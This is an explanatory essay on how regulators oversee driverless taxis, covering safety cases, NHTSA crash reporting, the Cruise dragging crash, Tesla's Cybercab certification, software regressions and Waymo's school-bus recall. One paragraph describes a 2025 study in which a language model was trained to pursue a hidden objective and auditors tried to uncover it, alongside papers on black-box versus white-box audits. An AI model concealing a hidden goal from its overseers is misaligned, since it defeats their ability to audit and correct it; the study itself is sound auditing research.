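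On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. But those working on it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for thirty years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over the safety case with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open and more than 30 per cent unclassified.

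Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence in their own favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Leveson thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence. She also complained that most writing on safety cases offered opinions and advice, with little data on whether safety cases make systems safer.

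The pedestrian example fits her description well. The engineer searched the logs for examples of the software detecting people, and he found 3,000. If his task had been to find people the software had missed, he would have seen at once that its own log was the wrong place to look. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were real evidence about its common failures, but they revealed little about the risk of a rare fire, and they made the people who should have looked for that risk less inclined to do so. A driverless taxi company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with few serious crashes might easily start to think the same way.

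### Independent reviewers and explicit doubts

Somebody other than the author must review a safety case, as defenders of safety cases usually point out, but this review can fail too. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without having read BAE's reports. A reviewer needs time, access to the underlying data and some reason to find fault. A reviewer who depends on the company for the next contract may lack that reason.

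Another remedy is to write the doubts into the argument. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that confidence in a claim should grow as reasons for doubting it are removed. The company would have to write something like "unless the log omits pedestrians whom the software failed to recognise" beside the first subclaim, then either produce evidence against that possibility or leave the doubt for the assessor to see. This largely meets Leveson's objection, because the company now has to look for ways it could be wrong. But it still chooses which doubts to write down, and people tend to think of doubts they can answer.

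The standard UL 4600 is meant to reduce that freedom. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. It requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and provides long lists of hazards, pitfalls and awkward situations that the writers of the safety case have to consider, including ones that hadn't occurred to them. It also requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests, so a company can follow it and still have to persuade somebody that its taxi is safe enough.

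Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clear enough for the people who operate the equipment to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the equipment is safe. This seems right, because a regulator learns most of what she gets from a safety case by challenging it, and she learns almost nothing from one that only its authors have read.

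### The American approach

The United States voted for the UN rules but doesn't require safety cases at home, where it relies on self-certification and voluntary guidance. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017), the last edition of that guidance, took what NHTSA called a "nonregulatory approach" and listed 12 safety elements for companies to consider, from cybersecurity to how a vehicle behaves after a crash. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a docket for public comments on a replacement, which it announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the replacement's fifteen possible chapters include one on safety cases and another on safety management systems. NHTSA plans to issue drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. The docket will stay open until at least six months after No. 185 is due to take effect.

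Binding rules may follow. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. Such a standard needs objective test procedures that manufacturers can use to make sure their vehicles comply. The central idea of the UN rules, a convincing argument that the taxi drives like a careful person, is hard to copy into an American standard because it isn't an objective test procedure.

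NHTSA does examine an automated vehicle before commercial use in one situation, when a company applies for an exemption from existing standards that the vehicle can't meet, perhaps because it has no manual controls. One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, so the applicant has to argue for a claim much like the top claim of a safety case. Since June 2025 the agency has been able to grant an exemption with narrow operating permissions and widen them as the system improves, because it found that terms fixed for a vehicle's life didn't suit software that keeps changing. Consumer Reports wants such exemptions to be limited and warns that broad findings of "overall safety" could replace enforceable standards.

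*Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025) is the best-informed defence of the American framework. James Owens is a former acting head of NHTSA and now chief legal and policy officer at Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles. He writes in a personal capacity, but his employer would benefit from what he recommends. He argues that slow type-approval regimes have held back development in many countries, while the more flexible American rules have made early testing easier and attracted most of the investment so far. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and he believes that human error has cancelled out the recent gains from safer cars. If automated vehicles can prevent many of those deaths, delaying their approval by a year also leads to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify which ones the delay caused.

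The Waymo figures lend this argument some support. Waymo could accumulate 271 million driverless miles partly because it didn't first have to convince a federal authority with a safety case, and those miles now provide better evidence than any written argument could have. But this reasoning is easier to accept when a fleet turns out well, and Uber was testing under the same federal framework in 2018 when one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

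Owens doesn't argue for keeping guidance voluntary permanently. He thinks developers need more certainty before they invest in large fleets, and fears that they will move abroad if the UN rules provide it first. He wants NHTSA to remove outdated rules, develop representative traffic scenarios and later base performance requirements on them, and set up a programme through which companies share the unusual situations they meet. The programme would also help assessors. If one company reported an encounter with a person pushing a pram, they could ask how every other company's safety case deals with that situation.

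Consumer Reports makes the opposing argument, that NHTSA or outside experts should independently assess a manufacturer's safety case. It welcomes the safety case and the management system in the UN draft, since a manufacturer has to justify its system before putting it on the road and keep the justification up to date. But it fears that NHTSA will adopt the safety case without independent review. If the manufacturer writes the safety case, judges it and certifies the result, the case becomes an "unreviewed self-attestation", and the company alone decides whether its system is safe enough. Consumer Reports also cites its own survey from December 2024, in which 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. The survey can't show that such a test would work, but people seem to want somebody to check the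 first subclaim.

The American positions on this point are closer than they look. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules. Transport Secretary Sean Duffy wants to lift limits on deployment and override the patchwork of state laws, yet the letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quote also calls for "mandatory Safety Management Systems". That would be a considerable change from guidance that companies may ignore, since those that most need it are presumably the most likely to ignore it. Until such a rule exists, a company can write an excellent safety case by following NHTSA's new chapter and still decline to show it to the agency.

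## What regulators are allowed to see

In the United States, a driverless taxi company can keep its safety case to itself, but it has to report a serious crash to NHTSA within five days and answer any follow-up questions from the agency under oath. A regulator might see anything from a press release to the numbers inside the neural network. Each kind of access helps more with some of the four questions about the taxi and the motorcyclist than with others.

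### From press releases to weights

The table lists the kinds of access from the shallowest to the deepest.

| What the regulator sees | Why the car acted | How often it fails | Whether the safety argument is sound | Whether the system is still the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public claims | Hardly ever | Roughly, if the company publishes miles as well as crashes | Only what the company claims | Only if the company announces its updates |
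| Incident reports | Sometimes, from the description | Number of crashes, but not crashes per mile | May contradict a claim | Yes, if they name the software version |
| Recorded vehicle data | What the car did and, in a full recording, what it detected | Only for the kinds of event it records | May contradict a claim | Yes, if the record includes the version |
| Supervised tests | Yes, if she can vary the scene and repeat it | For the scenes she tests | Checks one claim at a time | Only for the version on the track |
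| The maker's simulator and internal documents | Often, from the engineers' own analysis | For many scenes, if the simulator is accurate | The best source | Yes, from records of changes |
| Weights and training data | Rarely from weights; training data may show what examples were missing | Only by running the model | Training data may show a gap | Yes, by comparing the weights |

Deeper access isn't always more useful. An investigator can use a few recorded numbers to check whether a taxi braked, and having ten billion model weights would only slow her down. Even public material can start an investigation. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA about Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they break the speed limit in active school zones, and included links to three videos. On 9 October, the agency opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which lists four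 reports and no crashes.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's main regular source of information is an order it first issued in 2021, now in force as the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers companies that make or operate cars with an ADS, and makers of Level 2 driver assistance. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without those 30 seconds, they would not have to report a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

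The order defines a crash broadly. A taxi that touches nothing still counts as involved if someone alleges that it contributed, perhaps by stopping so abruptly that one car behind it hit another. A news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the deadline, even if the company hasn't checked whether the claims are true.

A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates. For cars with an ADS, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report the crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something, so regulators may never hear about a minor scratch that another driver causes to an ADS taxi.

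NHTSA made the latest changes in April 2025, and they took effect on 16 June. The agency wanted to streamline reporting, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) lists the end of reporting for some minor crashes among the significant changes. Dropping these crashes seems reasonable, since a scratch from someone else's bumper is usually weak evidence of how the taxi drives. But being hit from behind is probably the most common kind of crash for these fleets, so a company's count could fall after June 2025 without any change in its cars. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to first remove from the earlier figures the minor crashes that no longer need to be reported.

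NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative (the written description of the crash). The company has to mark the words it wants removed and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse. NHTSA sees the full report either way, but outside researchers may not see the information they need to work out why the car crashed and whether it was running the same software as the last car that crashed.

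The reports also have weaknesses that affect NHTSA itself. NHTSA warns users of the data that two companies may report the same crash with different details. The reports leave out the fleets' mileage. Nobody has to report an incident without a crash, such as a taxi driving past a stopped school bus, the kind of incident that led Waymo to issue a recall. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them some other way.

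The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule, but it gave the order's expiry date as April 2026, which doesn't match the order's text. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million. NHTSA needs that threat because companies write their own crash narratives, and in October 2023 one company omitted the most important fact from its narrative.

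### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had entered the crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters freed the woman, who survived with severe injuries.

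Cruise later explained that the taxi's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. After a side collision, the software could move the car as much as 100 feet. The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a faulty sensor.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services in the state. Dan Luu, a software engineer, has published detailed notes on the report, including the full timeline.

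The first news stories blamed the Cruise taxi for the whole accident. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, and its managers spent much of the night trying to correct the story. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, wrote in the company's chat that the taxi had driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the vehicle while it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash at those meetings and let it "speak for itself".

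| Date | Who received information | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10.05 am | Adviser to the mayor of San Francisco | Video over a poor connection | Nobody mentioned it |
| 3 October, 10.30 am | NHTSA | Video that froze or went black at important moments | Nobody mentioned it |
| 3 October, 11.30 am | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | Video; the two sides disagree about which one | Nobody mentioned it |
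| 3 October, 1.40 pm | NHTSA | Upload of the full video | Visible |
| 3 October, 2.37 pm | NHTSA | One-day crash report | Left out |
| 3 October, 3.30 pm | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, over a good connection | Officials noticed it and asked questions |
| 11 October | NHTSA | Ten-day crash report | Left out |
| 13 October | DMV | Nine-minute video without the clearest camera angles, then the full video | Visible in the full video |
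| 19 October | CPUC | Full video, two weeks after a request | Visible |
| 2 November | NHTSA | Thirty-day crash report | Described |

The public found out from Forbes, which asked Cruise about the dragging on 5 October and published the story the next day, citing a local politician. Cruise declined to comment and stood by a press release that didn't mention the dragging. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked for video from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the contact and running until the police told Cruise to switch off the automation. Cruise offered to show a video on a shared screen, and on 13 October it played one with six camera views, leaving out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the movement best. The DMV's officials weren't satisfied, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

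Nobody has established what the DMV saw on 3 October. The agenda for the meeting linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told lawyers from Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, while DMV officials believe he hadn't. A forensic examination of Wood's computer didn't settle the question. The lawyers also heard of employees who were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, one of whom reportedly said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and found no evidence that it had intended to mislead regulators. However, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and didn't interview any regulators.

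The lawyers considered the argument about the video irrelevant, because nobody disputes that Cruise failed to tell the DMV on 3 October that its car had dragged a woman 20 feet. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The ten-day report to NHTSA omitted the dragging because nobody had told the paralegal who prepared it to include it. Luu thinks the behaviour the lawyers condemned is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open than Cruise.

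NHTSA had the full video by the afternoon of 3 October. It was the best evidence of what the car did, but it was silent and played nine pictures at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them. City officials noticed the dragging that same afternoon, after watching the video several times. A regulator can learn a great deal from such a recording if told what to look for, but one who has been told that a Nissan caused the accident may well watch the Nissan and miss the dragging.

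### What it cost Cruise

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November. In December the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it shouldn't be penalised for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

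In January, Fortune (2024) reported that the alleged cover-up could lead to a fine of $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The CPUC settled for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution.

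These three penalties come to about $2.1 million, which is very little for a company that General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on. Losing the permit hurt far more, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. A regulator that can withdraw a permit therefore gives a company much more reason to be honest than one that can only fine it. NHTSA doesn't issue permits for ordinary operation, so it relies on fines, recalls and referrals to the Justice Department.

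The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it was running, how many miles they drove, and which software updates affected where they could operate. NHTSA doesn't routinely get this information from other companies, and it received it from Cruise only after the company broke the rules. An official could have used it to calculate a crash rate and notice when the system changed.

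### California, Britain and the UN rules

California requires companies to get a permit from the DMV to test or operate driverless cars, and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Companies testing these cars must report collisions, including minor ones, to the DMV within ten days. The DMV can also ask for recordings, as it did with Cruise, and suspend a permit if a company misrepresents safety information. It collects a yearly count of disengagements, the occasions when a test driver or the system ends automated driving. In April 2025 it proposed replacing this count with more specific reports on system failures and stranded cars. Those reports would tell the department more, because a high count of disengagements could mean either a poor system or a cautious driver.

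Since 1 July 2026, a state law has also let police officers issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company has to pass the notice on to the DMV. These notices give the department information that the company didn't write, including about mistakes that didn't lead to a crash, but only when an officer is there.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with what happened at Cruise. It makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an approved vehicle drives. The government can require the company to supply information, make its staff answer questions, and search its premises under a warrant. The company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and care.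 If the offence is connected with a death or serious injury that the vehicle causes, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The company must also nominate a person responsible for its information, who can be prosecuted too.

Under a law like this, Cruise would have had to show that it took care to tell regulators what they needed to know, not just that it meant no harm. A ten-day report by an uninformed paralegal would have been hard to defend. The risk is that frightened companies send everything they have, leaving officials to search thousands of pages for the important sentence. The main scheme isn't in operation yet. The government brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to 2026 and planned to have the rest in place in the second half of 2027.

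UN Regulation No. 185 adds a source of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description. Manufacturers will have to equip cars with automated driving systems to record data, monitor the cars in use and report safety problems to the authority that approved them. These duties can't start before 30 January 2027. UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier regulation for Level 3 systems, requires a small but useful record. The recorder logs the time when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, detects a collision or begins a manoeuvre to stop the car. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. The recorder needs room for only 2,500 entries, and it stores no camera images.

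Such a record would have been useful on the morning after the Cruise crash. It might have listed a collision and, a few seconds later, the start of a pullover maneuver. An official reading these two entries would have known that the car moved after hitting somebody, and could have asked where the woman was at the time without relying on Cruise to bring it up. The official would still have needed the video and the engineers to learn that the woman was underneath the car and why the software moved it.

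### Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA can also question a company before anything has gone wrong on the road. Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat taxi without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that it met all applicable federal standards and began selling rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an *audit query*, an investigation of the basis for that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000 and states that the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards didn't apply.

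A week later NHTSA sent its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), which contains 21 requests. A company officer must swear that the answers are complete and correct. False or incomplete answers can lead to the same fines as a false crash report, and falsifying or withholding information can bring up to 15 years in prison. Tesla must explain, for each standard, whether it used physical tests, engineering analysis, simulation or something else to establish compliance.

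Tesla must also hand over any evidence that the cars do not comply, even results from tests it considers invalid. This request guards against the confirmation bias Leveson saw in safety cases. If Tesla ran a brake test five times and discarded two results, NHTSA can find out why.

In several requests, NHTSA asks whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it. If so, Tesla has to explain how it could remove them afterwards, because federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that, in another request, NHTSA quotes the standard requiring a foot control to activate the brakes and asks how a car without a pedal complies.

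Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. The argument has some merit, since a brake pedal is no use to a passenger who isn't supposed to drive. NHTSA partly agrees, and has started work on eight changes to its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. But the existing standards remain in force until it finishes (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*). Unlike Tesla, Amazon's driverless taxi company Zoox petitioned the agency, and it received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

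Tesla had until 30 September to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has replied, but that the public file contains only one sentence, declaring the whole reply confidential. By early December NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

NHTSA can still do its job because its lawyers can read companies' confidential answers, but outsiders can't check how well the agency does it. An engineer at a rival company or a university might spot a weak argument about brakes that an official missed. Crash reports are more open to outside checking, because companies can request confidentiality for only three items and must mark the exact words they want withheld.

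NHTSA wouldn't learn much about how the Cybercab drives even if Tesla answered every request completely. Tesla has to describe the car's operational design domain, but most of the requests are about equipment and the reasoning behind the certification. If Tesla satisfies the agency on every point, officials will know that the car may legally do without a brake pedal, but not whether it stops for a person pushing a pram.

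### Is testing from the outside enough?

An official could test a car's safety system on a track without seeing anything inside the system. Researchers call this *black-box access*, in which the tester chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. *White-box access* lets her inspect the system's weights and internal numbers, and perhaps alter them. A third kind of access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

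*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a serious audit needs more than black-box access. A tester who works only from the outside has to guess which inputs will make the system fail. With the weights, she can calculate which small change to an image would shift the output most, and so find failures much faster. She can also examine parts of the system separately to look for the cause of a failure. Documents and training data give her ideas about where to look. The paper is about AI in general, not cars, but a test track has the same limitation, because a car may pass every scene the official thought of and still fail in others.

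*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests reflect how a system would behave in practice, whatever its design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Both papers can be right, since one holds that black-box access is necessary and the other that it isn't sufficient. It is still unclear how much a regulator gains from each further level of access, and whether that gain outweighs the drawbacks.

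In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is some evidence that access matters, though with so few teams the result could partly reflect skill or luck. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. The difference is important for a driving regulator because training data is much easier to understand. For example, an official who can't interpret the weights can still count how many recordings show someone pushing a pram at night.

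The Cruise crash suggests that ordinary documents can be more useful than either testing or access to the model's weights. To find the problem by testing alone, a tester would have had to place a dummy under the front of the car after a collision that the software classified as a side impact, and few people would have thought of that. But a tester who had read a one-page description of what the car did after each kind of collision might have noticed that it could drive up to 100 feet after a side impact, and asked how it made sure that nobody was underneath. One test with a dummy would then have answered her question much faster than studying the weights.

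Companies have good reasons to resist handing over weights. A competitor who obtained them would gain the product of years of work, and a government agency is an attractive target for thieves. Companies have less reason to withhold documents, because NHTSA already has procedures for reading confidential material without publishing it. Training data also raises privacy concerns, because street recordings show people who never agreed to appear in them, sometimes outside a clinic or their own home. An inspector can reduce that risk by viewing a sample at the company's offices or asking the company to blur faces, though blurring might hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

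One compromise gives a regulator most of what she needs. The company keeps the weights on its own computers and runs the model on scenes she supplies, including altered replays of a crash, while she watches and receives the results. Her specialists can examine the model's internal numbers there without taking a copy. She has to trust the company to run the right model or, better, have it record a digital fingerprint of the weights in each car, a short code that changes if any weight does. The company also has to keep the version that was driving when the taxi encountered the motorcyclist, because it may have replaced that version across the whole fleet before she asks.

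## Software updates and whether the approved system is still the same

An investigator can use a digital fingerprint of the software to confirm that today's taxis are not running the version that pulled out in front of the motorcyclist. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the difference matters, because changing one weight out of ten billion produces a new fingerprint, just as replacing the whole model does.

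An *over-the-air update* is a software change that a company sends to its vehicles wirelessly. It can contain new weights for a neural network, a rewritten rule, a corrected map, or a changed setting such as the distance the car keeps from cyclists. It can also change where the car may drive, for example by allowing it onto motorways. The car typically downloads the update in the background, checks the company's digital signature to make sure nobody has tampered with it, and installs it while parked. The sensors and brakes stay the same, so the car looks no different from the outside.

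Updates are a large part of the attraction of automated driving. When one human driver learns to look out for prams, other drivers don't improve. A taxi company can send the same correction to thousands of automated cars within days, but it can also send them a new fault just as fast.

### How a repair can break something else

Engineers call it a *regression* when a change to software breaks something that used to work. Suppose a tiny model gives each object ahead a score, and the car brakes if the score is above 1. The score is

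w₁ × (how much it looks like a person) + w₂ × (how much it looks like something on wheels)

and training has set w₁ to 1.2 and w₂ to −0.4, because things on wheels usually keep to their own lane. A pedestrian counts as 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so she scores 1.2 and the car brakes. Someone pushing a pram counts as 1 for both and scores only 0.8, so the car drives on. The company retrains the model on scenes with prams. Both features are present in those scenes, so training raises both weights by the same amount, say 0.15. The person with the pram now scores 1.35 − 0.25 = 1.1, and the car brakes.

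A bus stop down the road has a life-size poster of a footballer, which counts as 0.8 for looking like a person. The poster's score also depends on w₁, so it has risen from 0.96 to 1.08, although the engineers weren't thinking about posters. The car now brakes hard for the poster, and the lorry behind may run into the car.

Something similar happens at every small step when engineers train a real network. A correction for scene A shifts the output for scene B in proportion to

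a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

where a₁ is how strongly the output for scene A responds to a small change in the first weight, b₁ is the same for scene B, and so on through all n weights. For the pram and the poster, the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 0.8. Multiplying it by the step of 0.15 gives the poster's rise of 0.12. The shift is zero only if the terms cancel out, which is unlikely when two scenes have much in common. Often it helps, and a model retrained on prams may get better at wheelchairs too. But nobody can work out in advance every scene in which it does harm.

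Makers therefore test for regressions by running each candidate version through a library of recorded and simulated scenes, including past failures. A better overall score can hide regressions. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 100. The new version is better on average, but 60 of its failures may be in scenes that the old version handled well. A regulator should ask to see those 60, since they might all involve the same situation, such as a left turn at dusk.

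A company can also run the candidate in *shadow mode*, where it receives live sensor data while another version drives the car, and engineers compare the two versions' planned paths. This can't show how other road users would have reacted to the new version. Finally, the company can release the update to a few cars first and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. Thirty cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover 31,500 miles in a week, which is enough to notice a fault that appears every thousand miles but not one that appears every million.

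### How many miles each version gets

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives 150 miles a day per car. In four weeks it covers

3,000 × 150 × 28 = 12.6 million miles

If the company changes the software every four weeks, no version is driven more than 12.6 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the zero-event formula puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the version's death rate at 3 divided by 12.6 million, or about 24 deaths per 100 million miles. This bound is about 22 times the human rate of 1.09.

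Four weeks without a death is therefore very weak evidence of how deadly a software version is. A version as deadly as human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance of going four weeks without a death, and a version ten times as deadly would still have a 25 per cent chance. To bring the bound down to the human rate, the company would have to leave its software unchanged for about 87 weeks, without even repairing faults.

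Injury crashes are common enough to measure for each version. At the rate Waymo reports, 183 in 271.3 million miles, this fleet would have eight or nine in four weeks, compared with about 48 for human drivers. An official could see within a month that a new version was still much safer than human drivers. To find versions that are worse than earlier ones, she could investigate any that has 14 or more injury crashes in four weeks. This would raise a false alarm for about one version in twenty and catch 80 per cent of those that double the rate, but only about 15 per cent of those that raise it by a fifth. She would also need to know how many miles each version has driven, which companies don't routinely report to NHTSA.

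A regulator can pool the miles driven by several software versions if she has good reason to think that they behave alike in whatever she is measuring. If an update only corrects the map of Phoenix, she can pool the San Francisco miles from before and after it. For a retrained model, the company can run the old and new versions on the same large sample of recorded scenes. Pooling is reasonable if the two versions produce nearly the same path almost every time and the exceptions are irrelevant to the kind of crash she is counting. Similar crash rates are not enough to justify pooling, because with eight or nine crashes per version she could easily miss a sizeable difference.

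Pooling miles across versions also gives an average, which can hide a dangerous version. Suppose that 21 versions are half as deadly as human drivers and the 22nd, now on the road, is ten times as deadly as human drivers. If each version drives the same distance, the expected death rate over all 22 is 7 per cent below the human rate. The regulator and the company should also agree on the rule for pooling before they see the results. Otherwise, the company can pool the versions that did well and call the one that did badly a different system.

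### The school buses in Austin and Atlanta

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers generally have to stop, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's taxis had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused the taxis to pass stopped school buses only after a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do, and the older features relied on those predictions. After stopping for a school bus, a taxi could now wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the lights were still flashing.

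Waymo had sent the release to most of its taxis by mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected a taxi that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a taxi going around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it likely that there had been similar incidents before.

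Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and by 17 November every affected taxi had it.

Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it would do so and whether it had a suitable fix. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and NHTSA sent its formal questions the next day in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*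 (2025). Waymo announced the recall that week but refused to suspend service around schools because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The company filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished the repair. It listed 3,067 vehicles, 12 citations and no collisions. So NHTSA received a clear written explanation of the fault 16 weeks after the release that caused it.

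Crash counts would not have revealed this fault, because there were no crashes. Trying the release on a few cars first probably wouldn't have revealed it either. The taxis received 12 citations over roughly 18 million miles, or one per 1.5 million, so a first batch of 30 taxis would have had about a 2 per cent chance of receiving one in a week. A simulated school bus that kept its stop arm out for long enough might have exposed the fault, if somebody had considered that new predictions could affect how the taxi waits for a bus.

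### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the fix, an empty taxi stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The taxi sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the taxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

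The recall had changed the software so that it would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 12 January the taxi did stay stopped until a person gave it false information. The fix may therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still have failed to keep taxis from passing school buses. An official who compared the two software versions line by line would not have found the cause of this incident, because the false information came from a person in an office, who is also part of the system.

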